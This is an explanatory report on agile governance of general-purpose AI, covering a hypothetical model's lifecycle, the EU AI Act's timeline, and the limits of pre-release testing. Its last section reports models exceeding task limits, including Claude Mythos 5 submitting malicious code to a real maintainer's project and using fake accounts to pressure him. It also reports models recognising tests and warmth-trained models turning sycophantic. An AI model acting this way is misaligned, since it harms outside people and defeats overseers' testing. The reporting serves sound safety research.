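# Agile governance of general-purpose AI: monitoring and verification from development to retirement

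## What a general-purpose AI system goes through, and what overseers can check

General-purpose AI means a model, or a system built on one, that can do many kinds of task in many settings, such as drafting a letter, debugging a program, summarising a contract or operating a web browser. ChatGPT is a familiar example. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The governance of general-purpose AI consists of laws, public bodies, company procedures and outside checks.

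Developers keep changing general-purpose AI systems after release, and other firms modify them further. Many product rules suit these systems badly because they assume a finished product that an authority needs to examine only once. Agile governance is one proposed answer, in which oversight continues throughout a system's life and rule-makers follow a set procedure to revise the rules as evidence arrives.

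Generality makes these systems awkward to define in law. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers models that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that no precise list of those tasks is feasible. A model of any size that can only play chess falls outside the definition.

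### One model from training to withdrawal

Juniper is a hypothetical model that a developer builds on rented chips. Its life broadly follows the stages in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

Juniper's life begins with data. Staff collect text, images and code, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material. Then comes pretraining, in which software feeds the data through a network and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the network predicts the data well. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that the work consumes. The Commission describes it as typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by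 the number of training examples, and a common rule of thumb supplies the factor of six. If Juniper has 500 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens (fragments of words), the sum is

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations.

That figure measures how much arithmetic went in. It is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

During pretraining the developer controls everything except the building and the machines. It holds the data, the logs and the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The cloud company that rents out the chips can see how many are running, for how long and on how much electricity, but may know little about what they are being used for. The public sees nothing, but European law already applies. The trade news site PPC Land quotes a passage in which the Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the start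 of the large pretraining run. A developer whose model will pass the compute threshold for stricter duties must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will. A regulator may therefore learn that Juniper exists before anyone knows what it can do.

Pretraining produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is hard to direct. The developer trains it further on worked examples, then by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Staff alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. The records from these months are probably the most informative that Juniper will ever produce. They show which behaviour earned rewards, which versions cheated or failed, and which tests the team repeated. Very few people read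 them. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers know about the safety problems that arise during development, but outsiders mostly do not. Under the AI Act, the developer must write technical documentation covering the training process and testing. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, can request this documentation, which is the developer's own account of events.

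The company then begins internal deployment, in which its engineers use Juniper to write code and run experiments, some of them for Juniper's successor. This stage may last a few weeks or continue indefinitely, since nothing obliges a developer to release a model. The developer keeps the logs of what staff asked and what Juniper did. Outsiders can see them only if a law or contract gives them access or the company chooses to share them.

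At release the model becomes part of a system. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Juniper gains a chat window, filters that block certain requests, and an application programming interface (API) that lets other firms' software send it questions. For the first time, a large number of outsiders can examine its behaviour. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must also publish a summary of the training content and give firms that build on the model a description of its capabilities and limits. But outsiders who test the model see only its answers, while the weights and usage logs remain on the developer's servers.

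Four months later, the developer trains Juniper on new examples so that it refuses fewer harmless requests. The developer also replaces one of the filters and connects Juniper to a more current database. The name in the menu stays the same. Customers may notice that a prompt that used to work now fails, but only the developer has the list of changes and the test results from before and after. An outside researcher can do little more than repeat earlier questions and compare the answers. Under European law, Juniper is still the same model, because the Commission counts everything the provider does to a model after the first training run as part of its lifecycle. The developer must keep the model's documentation current throughout that lifecycle.

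A logistics company now connects Juniper to its email, order book and payment system, using scaffolding, additional software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. The model's weights haven't changed, but a mistake that used to produce a bad paragraph can now send money to the wrong supplier. Control is split between the developer, which supplies the model, and the logistics company, which decides what it may do. The evidence is also split. The developer's logs contain the requests, the logistics company's records show the payment, and the unpaid supplier knows about the harm. Anyone investigating the mistake would need evidence from all three.

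Other firms also alter the model itself. A medical software company fine-tunes Juniper, training it further on a small specialised dataset, in this case clinical notes. If the company uses the developer's interface, the developer can inspect the training examples and refuse the job. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company would take on the duties of a model provider only if its changes used more than one-third of the original training compute. For Juniper that is 2 × 10^25 operations, far more than any ordinary fine-tuning uses. Other rules on medical products may well still apply to the company.

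A year after release, under pressure from competitors, the developer publishes Juniper's weights. Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify on their own machines. Once they are published, nobody can take them back. Open source is a broader term that normally also covers the training code and, by some definitions, the data. The developer may still be able to count downloads but can no longer see how people use the copies. Someone in another country can train the refusals out of a copy, and the only evidence will be on that person's computer until something reveals it.

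Finally, the developer retires Juniper and shuts down the interface. Customers of the hosted version lose access, but the downloaded copies keep running. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) states that developers who release their weights or suffer a leak cannot in effect decommission the systems that others build with them. Hosting sites can delete their files, which probably stops casual users but not anyone who has kept a copy. The developer is left with an archive of old logs, if it decided to keep them.

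### Evaluation, monitoring and verification

These three words refer to different activities, though people often use them loosely for any kind of checking. What a result can support depends on which activity produced it.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, run at one time under stated conditions. Suppose that, a month before release, the developer gives Juniper 200 hacking exercises and it completes 60. Juniper has a command line, no internet access and two hours for each exercise. The result describes that version of Juniper with those tools and that time limit. It may be a poor guide to what Juniper can do after the spring update or when connected to a payment system.

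Monitoring is repeated or continuous observation of a developer, a system or its use. After release, Juniper's developer might count each week how often the model, when acting for a customer, tries to open files it has no permission to read. A single week's count means little, but a rise from 3 attempts per million sessions to 40 in the week after an update is a reason to examine the update. Monitoring requires access to the stream of events, so the developer can monitor hosted Juniper but not the downloaded copies.

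Verification means checking a developer's or a state's claim against evidence that the claimant does not fully control. Juniper's developer has declared 6 × 10^25 operations. The Commission's guidelines provide for two ways of estimating training compute, one from the model's architecture and one from the hardware, and an inspector can set one against the other. If the cloud company's billing records show 50,000 chips running for 35 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and achieving about 40 per cent of that in practice, then

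50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (3.02 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 6 × 10^25.

The declaration is consistent with the cloud company's records, but those records would not show a second training run on someone else's chips. Even a correct declaration of compute does not establish whether Juniper is dangerous.

The activities can overlap. An outside laboratory that repeats the developer's hacking exercises on the same version of the model is both evaluating the model and verifying the developer's published score. If the developer only announces the score, it has done an evaluation without verification.

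Overseers can check only the information that exists at the time. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) divides an AI system's life into windows according to the information available in each. Before deployment, this includes design choices, characteristics of the training data and documented limitations. Patterns of actual use, incident reports and complaints come later. Some relevant facts, such as the state of competition, lie outside the system altogether. The paper recommends matching duties to windows, so that no one judges a design decision by information that appeared only in use. For example, the official who reviews Juniper in the month before release cannot be expected to know about the logistics company.

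### The argument for agile governance

The idea is older than the current generation of AI systems. In 2021, ministers of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation*. It called on governments to assess their regulations in more iterative and flexible cycles, monitor what new technologies imply for regulation, and keep learning. As its title suggests, much of its purpose was to help innovators. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) applies the approach to AI. Its tools include voluntary codes, rules that fix an outcome but not the method, and regulatory sandboxes, which are temporary schemes, typically of about six months, in which a regulator waives certain rules for a firm and learns from the trial.

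In *Agile AI governance*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga (2026) argue that the most serious operational risks emerge after deployment, as systems adapt and interact with others, and that always-on monitoring should replace periodic audits. Banifatemi works for the technology company Cognizant, and the article offers a Cognizant monitoring product as an example. A politician who promises "agile" regulation could mean constant monitoring, which adds a burden, or a sandbox, which loosens rules for a while.

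Agile governance combines two commitments. Overseers keep examining a system for as long as people use it, and lawmakers decide in advance how and when they will reconsider the rules. Either commitment is possible without the other. A regulator could watch Juniper daily under a statute that nobody can amend, or a parliament could rewrite its AI law every year without anyone examining Juniper after its release. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes both for public institutions, with a review on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months, and preset triggers that bring in stricter controls if certain capabilities or incidents appear. Xavier has not tested the proposal.

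The case for such arrangements runs as follows.

1. Systems change after any single check. Juniper's developer updates it, customers give it tools, and other firms retrain it.
2. Evidence of harm arrives late. Some failures show up only in use, and the people who notice them may have no route to the developer or the regulator.
3. Rules take years to amend, while the technology moves within months; scholars of regulation call this the pacing problem.
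4. Therefore oversight must be continuous, and its rules must be open to revision.

Besides the three premises above, the conclusion assumes that overseers can obtain and understand useful evidence while there is still time to act, and that the benefit justifies the expert staff, intrusion into companies and greater official discretion involved. The OECD acknowledged in 2021 that flexible rules may leave more to case-by-case judgement, for which governments then have to win public support. Someone could accept all three premises and still prefer general law, such as liability for negligence, because rules that aren't specific to a technology seldom need amending when the technology changes. Someone else could conclude that development should slow down until ordinary institutions can keep up.

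The later sections examine this argument in a slightly different order, starting with the claim that rules take years to amend, in the section on lawmaking. The section on testing before release then examines whether systems change enough, or behave differently enough in use, to undermine a single check. The comparison of hosted, open-weight, internal and built-in systems covers where such changes escape notice. The section on monitoring and incident reports covers how late the evidence of harm arrives and what anyone can still correct by then. The sections on the measurements that trigger oversight, on checks inside the developer, and on verifying chips and training examine the assumption that overseers can see enough in time. The section on revisable laws covers whether drafters can make amendment faster, and the one on slowing development considers changing the speed of the technology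 instead.

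## Why lawmaking falls behind AI development

Agile governance rests partly on the claim that rules take years to amend while AI changes within months. This is the easiest of its premises to check, because legislatures and AI companies both date their work. People who make the claim usually draw on the pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma or the evidence dilemma. Writers often treat these as one idea because they overlap, but each describes a different difficulty and leads to different advice.

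### Speed, entrenchment and missing evidence

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than law. In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), Larry Downes argued that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. A statute written for this year's systems is then slightly wrong next year and badly wrong in five years. If speed is the only problem, lawmakers can work faster, write rules that seldom need changing, or slow the technology down. Agile governance takes the first approach. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga even claim that pilots and regulatory sandboxes show how policy can evolve as fast as technology, though a pilot with a handful of firms is very different from a law that binds everyone.

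David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described another difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government could redirect it cheaply but can't foresee its effects. Once the effects are visible, so many people and firms depend on the technology that redirecting it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised avoiding this by developing technology in small steps, keeping designs flexible and decisions decentralised, and limiting the damage from mistakes. For the hypothetical model Juniper, this would mean deliberating most carefully before publishing its weights, because that step is irreversible.

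Adam Thierer, an American policy scholar who favours light regulation, has called Collingridge's dilemma a restatement of the pacing problem with more stress on its social causes. But the two differ, because faster lawmaking would solve only the pacing problem. A parliament that could pass any law overnight would still not know which law to pass in a technology's first year, and in the tenth year it would still face millions of people whose work depends on the technology it wants to change.

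Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Acting early may entrench an ineffective measure, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to harm. Collingridge worried about technology becoming entrenched, and the evidence dilemma adds the worry that a bad rule will too. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but by setting out what researchers know and where the gaps are, they in practice make a case for producing evidence sooner.

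The dilemma is much sharper for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence on AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities robust, while evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Waiting for stronger evidence may not help much. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

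### How fast AI has changed

Counting new models is a poor way to measure the speed of AI development, since a developer can give a small change a new version number. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the index, set the scale by giving 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. A point has no meaning outside the scale, so the index is useful mainly for comparing progress in different periods.

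Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up by fitting two connected straight lines to the best score at each moment between December 2021 and December 2025. Of the 5,000 dates it tried for the change in slope, 8 April 2024 fit best. The best score rose by about 8.3 points a year before that date and about 15.5 points a year afterwards. A gain as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 takes nearly two and a half years at the earlier rate and less than sixteen months at the later one.

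The change of pace is more certain than its exact date. When Epoch AI repeated the fit on resampled data, the 90 per cent range for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The fit uses only 17 record scores. In a second analysis, which separates models by type and uses data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates progress at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, work through intermediate steps before they answer.

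Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, has since set a new record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Extending the reasoning-model trend to that week gives about 168, with 174 at the very top of the 90 per cent range. Bogaart and colleagues treat the score as a single data point and leave open whether AI's growing role in AI research contributed to it. Gaps of a few points are also uncertain. For example, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, while Epoch's later figure for the same model is 169.

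AI companies have also not all sped up at the same time. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread running since 2024, breaks the index down by developer and finds that OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On that reading, each company accelerated once, rather than the whole industry accelerating twice.

How much of this matters to a lawmaker depends on the law's purpose. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on the fourth, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Benchmarks may also overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines the length of task that AI completes successfully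 80 per cent of the time, comparing estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own staff's use of AI. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

A labour ministry may therefore have more time than the index suggests, but a computer security agency probably doesn't, because the speed-up is clearest in programming. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

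Even a review of the evidence goes out of date quickly at this rate. The review by Bengio and colleagues covered research published before December 2025, when the record reached 155. Nine months after the review came out, the record was 174.

### The AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems into unacceptable, high and limited risk according to their use. Software that ranks job applicants counted as high-risk because of how employers use it. A model that can rank applicants, write poems and explain chemistry has no single use that could determine its category. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, made several changes to the proposal, including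 a new chapter on general-purpose models.

The European Commission's draft AI law illustrates the pacing problem, since it was out of date before it became law. But the slow procedure also gave legislators time to fix it. If they had adopted the Commission's text in 2022, the law would have had no chapter on general-purpose AI, which is what most people now mean by AI.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. The table below lists the main stages alongside the public models that topped Epoch's index at release. Epoch's data begin in December 2021, so the first row leaves out the earliest months.

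| Interval | Length | Models that set a record | Best score by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to entry into force, April 2021 to August 2024 | 39 months | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 |
| Entry into force to general-purpose duties, August 2024 to August 2025 | 12 months | o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o3-pro | 148 |
| General-purpose duties to enforcement powers, August 2025 to August 2026 | 12 months | GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 | 162 |
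| Enforcement powers to the first high-risk duties, August 2026 to December 2027 | 16 months | So far GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 in November 2026 |

If a new law also took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force, and the best score kept rising by 14 points a year, the score would rise by about 46 points in that time, roughly the difference between GPT-3.5 and Claude Fable 5.

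During the third interval, developers of general-purpose models had legal duties, but the Commission could not fine them for breaches until enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists what the AI Office now enforces. Besides the technical documentation and training summary, every provider needs a copyright policy, and providers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

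The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law from July 2026, delayed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software and medical products that contain AI. The deadline for stand-alone systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for systems built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The last main part of the Act will therefore apply more than seven years after the European Commission proposed it.

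The main reason for the Omnibus was that technical standards were unfinished. The EU AI Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which tell companies how to test a system or keep its records. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act's text was final. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. European Parliament Research counts one finished standard, on quality management, published in October 2026. The same timetable lists delays in setting up national governance as another difficulty behind the Omnibus.

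As of October 2026, the European Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models. It pointed developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not create the presumption of legal compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

None of these delays came from a sudden jump in what AI can do. Hiring software existed in 2021, and the standards for it would probably have been late even if AI progress had stopped that year. The AI Act is therefore evidence of two kinds of lag. The missing chapter on general-purpose models was a failure of content, which faster amendment could fix. The standards were missing because of a lack of capacity, which changing the deadline does not fix.

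The Omnibus also shows how quickly the European Union can change a law under pressure. The European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), is dated 19 November 2025. The European Parliament (2026) voted on its amendments on 26 March and its final position on 16 June. Negotiators failed to reach a deal expected in late April. Mondaq's legal briefing, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, attributes this to disagreement over the list of regulated products. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal and six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

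That is fast by legislative standards, in large part because the central change simply replaced one date with another. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that EU legislators mainly gave themselves more time. The demands on high-risk systems, which Raposo considers excessive, remain. On this view, the legislators learned from experience that they weren't ready, and put off deciding whether the rules were right.

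The criticism is fair when applied to the postponement but less fair when applied to the rest of the deal. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a report on the provisional deal of May 2026, also describes a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and on the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from December 2026. Legislators can evidently add a narrow prohibition within months when few people will defend what it bans.

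### Where the time goes

Drafting and consultation took the first fourteen months. The European Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020, collected comments until June, and used them to draft a proposal by April 2021. Consultation is slow partly because it has to reach people who don't follow AI policy for a living, such as hospital managers or makers of machine tools. They are often the ones who can tell that a rule won't work.

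Negotiation took longer. The Parliament and the member states' governments each had to settle their own position before they could bargain with each other, and they reached a political agreement only in December 2023. Checking the text, translating it into the Union's 24 official languages and holding the formal votes took until the following summer. A smaller legislature with a solid majority could move faster, but it could also pass a flawed law more easily.

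Regulators need enough staff to apply a law once it exists. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office gained the power to demand access to frontier models. In the year before, developers had set eight records on Epoch's index, a count that excludes every model that didn't set one. Bengio and colleagues observe that the pace of development makes it harder for institutions to build enforcement capacity. Better salaries and faster recruitment would help, and neither requires amending the Act.

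Litigation can add more years than all the earlier steps. The Commission fined Google €2.4 billion under competition law in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the EU's highest court settled the matter in September 2024. A dispute over a fine under the general-purpose chapter could not have begun before August 2026, so a case of similar length would run into the 2030s. The models at issue would be long out of date by then, though the ruling would still guide later cases.

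These steps can overlap, as standards work and legislation did from 2023, and the section on revisable laws covers ways to shorten some of them. But each step also serves a purpose. For example, companies facing fines want a chance to defend themselves in court, and countries want a say in the laws they must enforce.

### Does the law need to keep up?

The most serious criticism of the pacing problem is that it treats technology as an outside force that advances at its own speed while lawmakers react. AI companies choose what to build and when to release it. Epoch found the fastest progress in programming and mathematics, which developers had targeted and where a computer can check the answers automatically. Progress also depends on chips and buildings. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.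 That growth depends on funding and on government decisions about building permits, power connections, taxes and export licences. If governments help set the speed, they are partly responsible for a wide gap between law and technology.

The critics' second point is that much of the law doesn't need to keep up. A swindler who has Juniper write the letters is still committing fraud. Someone whose carelessness injures another person may have to pay compensation, whatever tool was involved, and product safety law applies to a new machine on the day it goes on sale. Judges extend such rules to new facts without waiting for a legislature. On this view, the law falls behind when statutes are written about particular kinds of AI model.

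The European Commission accepts on its *AI Act* page that existing legislation gives some protection, but calls it insufficient for the specific challenges of AI. One reason it gives is that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. For example, if a program unfairly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may have no way to show it, even where discrimination law is sound.

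Existing law was enough in *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in a New York federal court. In March 2023, lawyers for a man suing the airline over a knee injury filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The rules of federal procedure don't mention AI, but they have long required lawyers to make reasonable inquiries before they put a claim to a judge. In June, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. ChatGPT had been released less than seven months earlier, and the European institutions were still negotiating the AI Act.

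But conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The airline's lawyers looked for the cited decisions and couldn't find them, the people responsible had signed their names, and the judge already had power over them. Nobody needed to know how ChatGPT worked or see OpenAI's records.

Existing law was harder to apply to nudifier apps. A person who finds a fake nude picture of herself online may have a claim under privacy, harassment or data protection law against whoever made or spread it, but she often can't identify that person. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise publishing such pictures, but they have until June 2027 to comply, and it too mainly targets the person who circulates the image. The company that sells the app can argue that its customers choose the photographs. The new prohibition applies to the system itself. It is too recent for anyone to know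 how well it works, particularly against developers outside Europe and open-weight image models that people run at home.

Even this failure had little to do with the speed of AI, because legislators had years of warning. An app called DeepNude offered the same service in 2019, two years before the Commission's proposal, but the AI Act that legislators finished in 2024 still didn't ban such tools. Later image generators were better and cheaper, which probably made the harm more common.

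General law works best when the harm is visible, the courts can reach the person responsible, and a penalty or compensation afterwards is an adequate remedy. It also leaves less AI-specific law to keep up to date. It does much less to address the evidence dilemma, because a court usually sees a company's records only after someone has been hurt and has sued. Negligence law does not require Juniper's developer to tell a regulator that a large training run is under way, or to let outsiders test the model before release. A legislature that wants such information in advance has to write AI-specific disclosure and access duties, and those are the rules most likely to need revising when the technology changes.

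## Why a test before release does not settle whether a system is safe

Testing before release is probably the most familiar duty a legislature could impose on AI developers, since cars, aircraft and medicines already go through it. A crash test stays informative because the factory keeps building the same car. Juniper's score of 60 out of 200 on the hacking exercises is a less reliable guide to its later behaviour, because the testers may have stopped too early or Juniper may have detected that it was being tested. After release, its developer and customers also change it, and its users do things that nobody tried beforehand.

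### Tests that stop too early

An AI agent, a model that plans and acts over many steps, uses tokens to process input, reason and act. Long attempts cost money, so testers limit the tokens an agent can use, and an agent that reaches the limit fails the task.

To measure how much the token limit matters, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave frontier models increasing token budgets on the same tasks and recorded the success rate at each level. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks in one cybersecurity suite only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. A harder exercise, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. A laboratory that stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have reported that none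 of the models could complete the exercise.

Agents need more computing for tasks that take people longer, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the best models succeeded 80 per cent of the time at those that take people about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and at those that take 14 hours when given 50 million.

A criminal can use more tokens than the tester's budget allowed. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, 30 million tokens cost $150. If the price falls after release, more people can afford longer attempts, even if the model hasn't changed.

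Extra computing doesn't help on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. These results suggest raising the budget until the model stops reaching harder tasks, an approach AISI is developing under the name "minimum informative budgets". If Juniper was still solving new exercises when its two hours ran out, its score of 60 out of 200 is a minimum estimate of what it can do.

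### Models that recognise a test

For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that engineers had deliberately written to recognise emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A language model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that this had become more common and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

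Some of the most detailed evidence on this problem comes from an incident at AISI. In July 2026, a month after Anthropic deployed its model Claude Mythos 5, AISI gave several models a security exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on and some safety filters off to find out what the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. According to AISI (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

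The set-up was partly to blame. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had misconfigured the exercise so that it had no apparent solution, and had not told the models to avoid deceiving people. Mythos 5 had also described the maintainer as a "persona", as if the person were part of the exercise. If the model mistakenly believed this, the incident is weak evidence of how it treats people it knows to be real.

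Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that explanation by replaying the incident (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). During a long task, software periodically summarises an agent's work so far, and the agent continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, unconnected person and that the internet was real. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no statements to all 16. A simulator answered the model's commands, so nothing reached the outside world.

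Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 factual statements in place. But when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, about four statements were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person. An explicit instruction in the summary not to attack worked much better than the factual statements, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

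An honest mistake is an unlikely explanation, because correcting the mistake in the replay changed the model's answers but not its conduct. The result also gives testers a reason to count bad behaviour even when a model says its surroundings are fake, as Järviniemi and colleagues recommend. It does not establish how often Mythos 5 would attack anyone in ordinary use, with its safeguards on and no hacking task to finish. The replay was itself a simulation, which the model may have noticed. Correcting such a mistake may also change the model's conduct in other cases. When Anthropic replayed a separate incident from its own security tests, Mythos 5 ignored hints that the internet was real but stopped when the evidence was unambiguous.

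Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
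| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom deserve different amounts of trust. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, which is more reassuring. But the newer Anthropic models, including Opus 5.5, often suspected that the exercise was a test of their alignment, meaning whether they respect the limits people set for them, whereas Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may have become better behaved or better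 at spotting the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing about what caused the drop in AISI's results. Anthropic has some evidence that better training was a cause. It found that adding alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate from training. In its simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against roughly 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These findings make it plausible that training helped, but they don't measure how much of the drop came from training.

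A model may behave better than usual in a test if it suspects that its alignment is being examined, or worse if it thinks its victims are imaginary. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32 per cent figure could overstate what it would do to a real target. Even if it believed this, it was still breaking the limits of its task. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists undetected evaluation awareness as a limitation of the company's own assessment.

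More realistic tests would help, but they can be riskier to run. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default, which is a sensible response to what happened in July. However, an offline imitation of the internet is probably easier for a model to recognise as a test.

### Changes after release

Even a change that looks cosmetic can matter. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found this by making OpenAI's GPT-4o and four open-weight models friendlier. They rewrote the models' side of real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned each model on the result. They then compared the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

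Warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. The average increase was 7.4 points on plain questions, 11.9 when the user mentioned being sad, and 12.1 when the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief. For example, a warm model was more likely than the original to agree with a sad user who thought the Earth was flat.

Standard tests would have missed most of this. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on common benchmarks of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge benchmark. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so fine-tuning itself was not the problem.

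The change also took little training. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, used 1,617 conversations, far too little training to make a company a model provider under the European Commission's guidelines. Merely instructing two models to be warm also made them less accurate, though less consistently than training did. Anyone building a companionship app on Juniper could write such an instruction in an afternoon.

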